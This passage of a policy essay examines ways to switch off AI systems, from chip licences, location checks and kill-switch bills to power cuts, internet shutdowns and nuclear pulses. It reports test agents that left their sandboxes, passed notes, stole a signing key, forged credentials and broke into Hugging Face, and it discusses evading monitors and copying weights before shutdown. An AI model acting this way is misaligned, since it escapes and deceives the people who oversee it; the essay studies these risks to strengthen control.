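The number of chips also makes it difficult to keep people in charge of licences. If five million chips had 30-day licences, the issuer would have to renew about 167,000 a day, or about two a second. Software would have to sign the renewals, and an AI system that got into that software could renew its own chips. The issuer could reduce this risk by having officials approve a list of chips once a month, perhaps with a threshold scheme that requires several of them to agree. The signing computer would then renew only the chips on the list.

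### What exists, and how people might defeat it

Several parts of the licence already exist. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the necessary features, according to CNAS, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the startup Mithril Security showed how the security module of an Intel processor could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model (Wired, 2024).

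CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading companies could make the remaining parts secure enough with 18 months to four years of work. Almost three years later, no leading company appears to have announced an AI chip that needs such a licence to run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version, with a separate processor beside the AI chip that could prove claims about what the chip has done and will do. Aarne and Petrie think it would be most useful for international agreements in which neither side would trust the other's claims.

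Most of the work still to be done is protecting chips from people who physically have them, such as a smuggler who can spend months probing one in a workshop. The blogger struct (2024) compares chip licences with digital rights management, the locks that film and game companies use to prevent copying. People have broken many of those locks, and once one person has unlocked a film, everybody can share the copy. Opening a chip by hand unlocks only that chip, however, and training a leading model takes thousands of them.

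A flaw in the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would be much worse, because a single program could then unlock every chip of the same type. The chip therefore has to reject firmware that the manufacturer didn't sign, as well as old versions with known flaws. CNAS suggests starting with "tamper-evident" chips, on which any attempt to interfere leaves visible marks, and working towards chips that resist tampering altogether. Engineers have also proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks through each chip. Each block would check the licence independently, so an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

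Stealing the issuer's signing key would be easier than opening thousands of chips. The thief could then license any chip but couldn't use the key to stop one, because chips halt only when a licence runs out. To stop other people's chips, an attacker would have to block their renewals or get them to install bad firmware. If the chips instead had a kill switch that worked by command, whoever stole its key could stop every chip at once. Licences are safer for the owners in this respect, but the theft of a licence key may go unnoticed for a long time because the chips keep running.

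### Checking where a chip is

An issuer has to know that a chip has been smuggled before it can refuse to renew the chip's licence for that reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends tracking advanced chips and adding location features to keep them away from terrorists and other rogue groups, much as governments track uranium. American politicians are mainly concerned about China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

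The most promising check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ v · t / 2,

where t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of light in an optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds.

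A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, since a busy network can delay a reply even from a nearby chip. A chip stored in a warehouse sends no reply. A smuggler who managed to extract the chip's secret key could also use a computer in Singapore to reply in its place.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, finds that these checks would be affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also finds significant shortcomings and argues that they have received too little attention. It recommends combining timed messages with physical inspections, and having an independent body run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip company could have such a conflict because finding smuggled chips may also reveal that it sold them to the wrong customer.

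### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. A supporter argued in a statement from the committee that the act would deny adversaries computing power and protect American jobs.

The committee's version gives the government a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. Because the requirement is about detecting smuggling, a chip that can't be switched off remotely could meet it. So could a chip with no new technology, because "periodic" inspections at the customer's site also count as a mechanism. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the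 Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, rightly objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, or the customer can hide the evidence before the inspectors arrive.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, but the company's later actions support it. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that AI-focused cloud companies outside the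 United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for government audits.

The act is now part of a larger package. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding the chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The bill's text, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the House could vote on it that same week. Location checks were close to becoming law, but Congress had not yet passed them.

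A location check doesn't reveal who is using a chip over the internet. A Chinese company could rent computing time on chips in Malaysia without moving them. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. This legal requirement would not change the chip itself.

### Why China and Nvidia object

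China raised the issue before Congress had voted on anything. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator met Nvidia about "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). No country wants a rival to be able to shut down the chips that its research laboratories and banks depend on. In July 2026, when American lawmakers were moving the chip measures into the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

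Nvidia denied the accusation and rejected the idea of back doors and kill switches in a post published in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers", because one flaw could disable chips everywhere. Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic lights as well as data centres. The company likens a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car, and warns that customers would stop trusting American technology.

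Some of Nvidia's argument doesn't apply to the CNAS proposal. Nvidia objects to "secret" back doors and to switches that work without the user's knowledge, but CNAS wants a published mechanism, used mainly on specialised data-centre chips, so most scanners and traffic lights would be unaffected. The parking brake is still a fair comparison, even for a documented licence, because the buyer knows about the remote control but can't refuse it. Nvidia accepts features like "find my phone" because they are optional and the user controls them. A control on smugglers can't be optional, as Nvidia has since found with Fleet Intelligence, which some of its customers must now use. Fleet Intelligence only checks location, so Nvidia can require it and still oppose kill switches without contradicting itself. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate that no company can stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026,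 *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

The hardest disagreement is over who would control the back door. Chinese buyers have good reason to reject a chip that the American government can stop, and American officials would be very unlikely to accept one that the Chinese government can stop. A chip that halted only if both governments agreed might be acceptable to both, but it would be useless for enforcing American export rules. It might work for a treaty to limit dangerous AI systems, if the two countries wanted one.

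### Three earlier back doors

Governments have tried to reserve access for themselves before, mostly for surveillance. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between the standards institute NIST and the Treasury Department, and investigators would need legal authority to get both halves.

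As far as anyone knows, no outsider ever obtained those keys. But about a year after the announcement, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could keep the chip's encryption while making the government's access useless. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years. In its post, Nvidia blames flaws that let "malicious parties" tamper with the system, and says adversaries could have exploited its centralised design. The main published flaw helped users escape surveillance, and nobody has shown that an adversary exploited the system. The closest parallel to Blaze's discovery would be a way for a smuggler to run a chip without a licence.

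Dual_EC is a method of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. NIST published it as part of a standard in 2006, with the NSA's strong support. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose certain values in the standard could have kept a secret that let them predict the numbers. The NSA, which had supplied those values, has never confirmed that it kept such a secret. The researchers' warning had little effect until 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly suggested that the NSA had kept one. NIST then advised people to stop using the method.

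The network equipment company Juniper used Dual_EC in some of its products with a value of its own. The design already had a place for a back door, and in 2012 intruders exploited it by secretly replacing that value in Juniper's code. The change would have let them read traffic that customers thought was private. Juniper announced the discovery in December 2015.

The third case involves telephone wiretaps. A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to be able to intercept calls when police have a court order, and the companies run the systems that do this. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several companies and reached those systems. China denied involvement. In November the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied some information about court-ordered requests, many customers' call records, and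 the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers seem to have had access for many months, possibly a year or two, before anyone noticed.

The hackers got into the networks through ordinary weaknesses, not because of the wiretap law, and would have found plenty to steal without it. But because of the law, each company also had a system from which a foreign intelligence service could learn whom the American police were watching.

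Outsiders took over Juniper's version of Dual_EC, and they reached the wiretap systems after breaking into the networks another way. Both intrusions went unnoticed for a long time. Three cases are too few to give a failure rate, and the successful back doors, if there are any, may still be secret. Someone who steals the means to listen can use it quietly for years, but the first use of a stolen kill switch is obvious because machines stop working. The thief can therefore surprise the victim only once, though once might be enough for a government about to start a war.

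### When AI searches for the flaws

AI is making hidden weaknesses much easier to find. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

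This is especially bad for secret back doors. If each examination of a product has a chance q of finding the secret, and the examinations are independent, the chance that it survives n of them is

S = (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose an expert who looks for a back door has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If ten experts look, the back door has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret. If somebody runs an equally skilled AI system on the product 1,000 times, that chance falls to about 0.004 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because repeated runs of one model tend to miss the same things. Even so, a designer can no longer rely on experts being few and busy. AI searches weaken documented access less, because its design is already public. Its key can stay safe even if everyone knows its code, although AI can still find mistakes in that code.

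Defenders can use the same tools and can start before a product goes on sale, but unlike attackers, they have to fix what they find. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public record of AI-found flaws and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4 per cent were fixed.

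Chips are harder still to repair, since a mistake in the circuits remains until the owner replaces the chip. Mistakes in firmware are easier to fix. In the CNAS design, the security module could stop the chip from running on outdated firmware, so owners would have to install each repair. But forcing an update on every chip is a serious power, and an attacker would want it as much as the licence key.

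A better defence is to prove before release that a whole class of mistakes is absent. In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies every logical step from the code to a stated property, such as "no input can make this software write outside its own memory". Such a proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones a tester tries. These proofs used to take enormous effort; the one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs.

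The code that checks a chip's licence is a very good candidate for this treatment. It is short and has one job, which is to let the chip run only with a valid, unexpired licence. Its makers can state that job exactly, whereas nobody can write down everything that a language model should and shouldn't do.

But a proof covers only the properties that people thought to state, and it assumes that the hardware works as they described it. Some of Anthropic's proofs, for example, apply to single-threaded programs and to inputs up to a set size. An attacker who opens the chip and alters its circuits breaks the assumption about the hardware. Someone who steals the signing key, or bribes an official to add chips to the approved list, can obtain a licence that the proven code will correctly accept.

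## Switching AI off: developers, data centres and networks

Chip licences take days or weeks to run out, which is too slow if an AI system is already doing damage. People would have to use ordinary measures, such as ending the program, cancelling its passwords, cutting the power to its data centre or disconnecting networks. Wider measures reach more copies of the system but also interrupt more unrelated work.

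| Measure | Who can do it | How fast | What it stops | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a process | Whoever runs that copy | Seconds | That copy | The job it was doing |
| Revoke credentials | The owner of each service the AI logs in to | Minutes for a known credential | Access to that service | Programs and people using the same credential |
| Cut a data centre's power | Staff at the site, or the grid company with their help | Minutes, or days if generators take over | Every copy at the site | Every other customer at the site |
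| Disconnect networks | Site staff for one building, a government for some countries, nobody for the world | Minutes for a building, about an hour for a country | Contact between copies, and with their tools | Payments, communications and much else |

These times start when somebody decides to act. In the best-documented case so far, the decision took much longer than the switching off.

### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

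In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software, so OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses for customers. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, which could reach the internet.

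The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They left notes for one another in Artifactory, found a way through it to the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes were among the unsolved 198.

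| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its cyber tests |
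| 8 July | Got back onto the internet | Nobody noticed |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face server processes and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the break-in |

The least disruptive chance to stop the test came on 27 June. Responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym and seen that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. No customer depended on the test, so ending it would have meant losing only some results. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The alarm had worked and people had correctly identified its source, so a more sensitive alarm would not have helped.

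Revoking the agents' credentials on 5 July kept them off the internet for only three days, until they got back on through a different flaw. On 13 July they stole Artifactory's signing key, the secret it uses to create valid credentials. Six days later, agents running on another prototype found key material that the first group had left in storage and used it to make themselves a new administrator credential. Revoking credentials can't keep out an intruder who can create new ones, so responders also have to replace the signing key, and then every legitimate user needs a new credential.

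OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy, even though it was searching its own machines and had every reason to be thorough. It reported that it had shut down all work with the prototype's model family by 23 July, but then found another version still in light use and shut that down on 29 July.

### Thirty minutes to explain an alarm

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if the staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

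The most valuable part of the new rule is that uncertainty leads to a pause. In June, responders who were unsure let the test run. OpenAI is also setting out more clearly who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

A 30-minute limit would have been short enough in July, because the agents took about three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, though that may be too favourable, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. The limit also comes on top of the time taken to notify staff, which OpenAI aims to do within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, so a dangerous run could continue for an hour without anyone breaking the rules. During the incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face until another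 wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI is therefore building tools that would end a test if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automatic shutdown works only if the monitor that triggers it detects the problem. Axios reports that when Anthropic tried 40 simulated attacks on its monitoring, 20 were never caught in ten trials and only eight were caught every time. Those attacks were designed to be hard to spot, but an AI system trying to avoid detection would also hide its actions. False alarms could do real harm in a hospital or a control room. They do little harm in a research test, so that is the right place to start with automatic shutdown.

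### The weekend Claude Fable 5 went dark

A developer can very quickly switch off a model that runs only on its own service. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, though its other models stayed on.

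The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department probably relied on a 2018 export law that lets it tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but never to cut off all foreigners worldwide.

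The damage was mostly inconvenience. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the loss of access stopped its writer's software project, for which older Claude models had already proved much less accurate. A company that relied on Fable 5 for customer service or security monitoring would have faced more serious disruption that weekend.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

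Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the break-in and the "awkward" use of an export law in June. But the text Lieu published, *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 13 July, before OpenAI or Hugging Face had said anything in public. The break-in therefore can't have shaped that draft, though it helped Lieu and Moran argue for the bill.

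The act would cover a company that meets all of these conditions:

- it operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system;
- it offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar;
- together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year.

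Read literally, the last condition would exempt a model released in March until the following January, because the model earned nothing the year before. By then the developer may have replaced it. The secretary of homeland security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, and could fix this problem by counting a whole family of models as one system.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down entirely. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

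The government could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". The act lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

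The first item is plausible, since models in controlled tests have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The last item is very broad. Stix and colleagues would reserve "loss of control" for harm on the scale of a national emergency, but the act's wording could cover a coding agent that deletes a file against instructions. A broad definition lets officials act before anyone dies, but it could also bring them more reports than they can handle, and it relies heavily on the requirement that an order be "proportionate".

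The secretary, acting through the director of CISA, would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, and tell users as far as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore keep a system off for a week before the secretary had to respond. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

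Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders. A company that earns R dollars a year from a model loses about R/365 in revenue for each day it is off, so the larger fine exceeds the lost revenue only if

R < 365 × $20 million = $7.3 billion.

A very successful model could earn more than that, so its owner might find it cheaper to pay than to obey the order. The attorney general could still ask a court to enforce it.

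The reporting rule is the slowest part of the act. It would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days.

### Would it have covered the cases behind it?

The act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI could argue that the whole break-in was part of a test. The government could reply that the act defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the act does not define "other structured testing", so the outcome would be uncertain.

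The revenue condition is a bigger obstacle. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the act covers systems offered to other people. The prototype had no customers or revenue. GPT-5.6 Sol might have qualified, but stopping Sol would have left the main attacker running. Congress could close both gaps by covering unreleased models and exempting tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment.

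The June order does not fit well either, because finding a new jailbreak is not one of the four kinds of incident unless someone has already used the jailbreak to cause one. The act would give the government a clearer power than the export law does, but that power apparently would not cover the June order.

The act is also unclear about open weights. It requires a covered company to be able to stop a covered system "of such covered entity". If this includes copies that other people have downloaded, no company could comply after publishing its weights, so the act would in effect forbid large companies from publishing them. If it means only the company's own service, which seems more likely, nobody is responsible for the downloaded copies, except that a cloud company hosting someone else's model could be covered if it earned $500 million from that model. Ten hosts that earned $100 million each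 would all be exempt. The bill does require the secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how developers make weights available.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

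### Cutting the power

If nobody can or will stop the software, people can cut the electricity. This works on any model, including one that has taken over the administrators' accounts, but backup power makes it harder. Large data centres typically have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that start before the batteries run out, often with fuel for a day or more.

After a fault on a power line in northern Virginia in 2024, data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected themselves from the grid almost at once and switched to backup power. Their computers kept running. The sudden drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, and grid operators had to bring it back down. If a power company cut the grid supply to a data centre whose operator refused to cooperate, much the same would happen, and the AI would keep running on diesel generators.

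The delay could matter a great deal. If a model's weights take up S bytes and the connection carries B bits a second, copying them elsewhere takes

t = 8S / B.

Sending 2 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes. An AI system that detected the power cut and had access to its own weights could send out a copy long before the generators ran out of fuel. Staff should therefore disconnect the network before the power.

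Some useful ways to cut power to data centres already exist. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button for fires, which can cut the backup supply too. One person can use it in seconds, and in a well-designed room it cuts the circuit without relying on software. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires large new electricity users, including data centres, to have equipment that allows the grid to cut them off in an emergency. But the law was written for electricity shortages, and in some situations a site may run its own generators instead, which frees up power for other users without stopping any computing. A shutdown system meant for AI would have to cover the generators as well, and some new data centres have their own gas-fired power plants.

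Owners could also make the decision to switch AI off easier by putting AI training on separate circuits. Few outsiders would notice if a training hall lost power for an afternoon. But a hall that serves customers may be running a hospital's records system alongside the dangerous model, and a single switch for the whole building would shut off both.

All of this assumes that officials know which building to switch off. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He prefers local power cuts wherever people can identify the targets, and then asks what options would remain if they couldn't.

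### Disconnecting the internet

Governments have shut down the internet in individual countries. In January 2011 Egypt ordered its few large internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country was offline within about an hour. A worldwide shutdown would be harder because the internet has no centre and its owners are spread over many countries. Vermeer examines three ways to attempt one.

The first is to attack routing. Networks constantly exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach, and these determine where data is sent. If the largest backbone networks all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would have to control nearly all of the companies that run these networks at the same moment, and most are probably outside the United States. Automatic monitoring might also detect the change and reverse it.

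The domain name system, which turns names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, looks easier to shut down because it depends on 13 root servers with 12 operators. Nine of the operators are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. More importantly, an AI system could save the numerical addresses in advance and carry on without the names, while its human opponents, who rely on names, could no longer find one another's websites.

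The last way is to disconnect the networks. More than 1,500 exchange points link networks, and over 600 undersea cables, existing or planned, connect the continents. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and smaller exchanges would still carry some of it, and a copy of an AI system may need only a few short messages to coordinate with other copies.

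Even a successful network shutdown would only contain the AI. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without email or internet phone calls. Meanwhile, payments, public safety and parts of the power and transport systems would fail. Briefly disconnecting one company's network, or even one country's, could still be worthwhile while there are still few copies and someone has a plan for finding them.

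### Nuclear explosions in space

Vermeer's most extreme option is to destroy electronics with nuclear weapons. A warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits below. The pulse can peak at about 50,000 volts per metre. That would put 500 volts across an unprotected one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components.

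Data centres are not out in the open, however. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse by about 20 decibels. The field inside is

E(in) = E(out) × 10^(−20/20),

or a tenth of the field outside, so 50,000 volts per metre becomes 5,000. Surge protectors help too. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much equipment would fail without actually setting off such a pulse.

Another difficulty is the number of weapons needed. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field stays above three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time because the atmosphere needs to recover between pulses, and a capable AI system might use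 the intervals to protect itself.

Other nuclear powers would see American warheads wrecking their infrastructure, which would look like the start of a nuclear war, and they might retaliate before anyone could persuade them otherwise. The pulses would also be most certain to damage power lines, which people need to stay alive. An AI with shielded machines or backups elsewhere could come out of the attack stronger than the people who ordered it.

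Vermeer also discusses releasing other programs to fight the AI, either by using up the computing power it needs or by hunting down its copies. These tools don't exist, and people might lose control of them as well. He concludes that none of the three approaches is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on preventing such a situation and planning together before a crisis. His argument against the nuclear option is convincing even if his estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, since five explosions over other countries could be enough to start a war.

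### Finding out whose system it is

People need to know what is attacking them before they can choose what to switch off. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's top security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four runs, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else.

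If China is behind the attack, the president might threaten retaliation. But if an AI has escaped everyone's control, the president might need China's help to shut down data centres there, and a threat would make that help much harder to get. Waiting to be certain which has happened, though, gives the agents time to spread.

Many participants thought that current capabilities were inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker really was a rogue AI, because in the scenario it had already spread so widely. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written in advance. The crises were invented and the findings are participants' opinions, so the exercise can't show what would work, but it does show how serious an early mistake about the attacker could be.

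The Hugging Face break-in was a small real example. When Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, it described a swarm of autonomous agents but didn't say whose they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies didn't compare stolen credentials until 20 July, when they realised they were probably investigating the same incident. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* measures the delay from the first break-in on 11 July to OpenAI's public account on 21 July.

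During those days Hugging Face could replace its own credentials and repair its servers, but it couldn't stop the agents, which were running on OpenAI's account. OpenAI could have stopped them in seconds but didn't know that it needed to. Developers could shorten this delay by keeping records of which agent used which outside service, and by having a contact whom victims can reach at any hour. This wouldn't work for stolen or downloaded models, whose operators don't want to be found.

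### Why people would hesitate

Someone who has to decide whether to switch off an AI system faces a certain loss now against an uncertain one later. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that a shutdown would prevent and C the cost of the shutdown. Switching off makes sense if

p · H > C, or p > C / H.

Suppose the possible harm is $100 million. If stopping a research test costs $100,000, a one in 1,000 chance of that harm is enough to justify stopping it. If the same model handles a bank's payments and stopping it costs $50 million, the chance has to be at least 50 per cent. People will therefore wait much longer to stop the model in the bank, even though it is no safer there.

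So dependence on AI weakens the off switch even when the switch works. Each company that builds its work around a model raises C, usually without telling the people who would have to decide whether to shut it down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Kill Switch Act worries businesses because a government order could stop a service they rely on. Everyone can also see an unnecessary shutdown, and the person who ordered it tends to be blamed. A shutdown that prevented a disaster may look just as unnecessary.

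OpenAI's staff hesitated in June even though C was close to zero, so it would be unwise to expect a manager to hesitate less when customers are calling.

A short pause is one way to limit disruption. A payment system can stop for five minutes without much harm, but a week-long stoppage would be a disaster, so the people on duty should be allowed to order a pause on weak evidence and leave longer shutdowns to someone more senior. Slowing a model down can also give investigators more time. If a swarm runs at a tenth of its normal speed, they have ten times as long, although honest customers have to wait too.

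### Would a fallback work?

Safe fallback systems would lower C more permanently. When Anthropic disabled its two newest models, customers could move to older ones. The Kill Switch Act would have the government consider requiring this kind of arrangement. An older model can run on the chips the newer one was using, so computing power would not run short. People also have a longer record by which to judge the older model.

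But the fallback must not share the fault that led to the shutdown. If a jailbreak works on the new model, it may work on the old one. If intruders control the developer's servers, every model on those servers may be compromised. In July, a second OpenAI prototype picked up the credentials the first had left behind, so replacing one model with the other would have achieved little.

Switching to another developer gives more protection but needs spare capacity. If the developer that shuts down serves a share s of all demand, the others have to increase their output by

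s / (1 − s).

If a provider with a 20 per cent share is switched off, the others need spare capacity equal to 25 per cent of their current load to take over its work. With a 40 per cent share, they need 67 per cent, and no company keeps that many expensive chips idle. Governments would have to decide beforehand who gets the remaining capacity, presumably putting hospitals and grid operators ahead of chatbots and marketing. The most critical users shouldn't depend on getting a share of it, and should be able to work without AI for a few days, as in the 72-hour test for plants.

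Any fallback also needs practice under realistic conditions. A company could switch its main model off for an hour on an ordinary working day, without warning most of its staff, and see what fails. It would probably discover connections that nobody had written down. Developers need a different drill, in which an inspector names a model and they have to find and stop every running copy. After the alert of 19 July 2026, OpenAI's engineers took ten days of searching the company's own machines to find and stop the last copy.

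## Routes that avoid the guarded systems, and the gradual transfer of control to AI

Anyone who wants to limit AI through infrastructure must find every way a harm could occur, including ways that involve no guarded system. This is a harder search than the one OpenAI's engineers faced, because they knew which machines to search.

### Three routes and two guards

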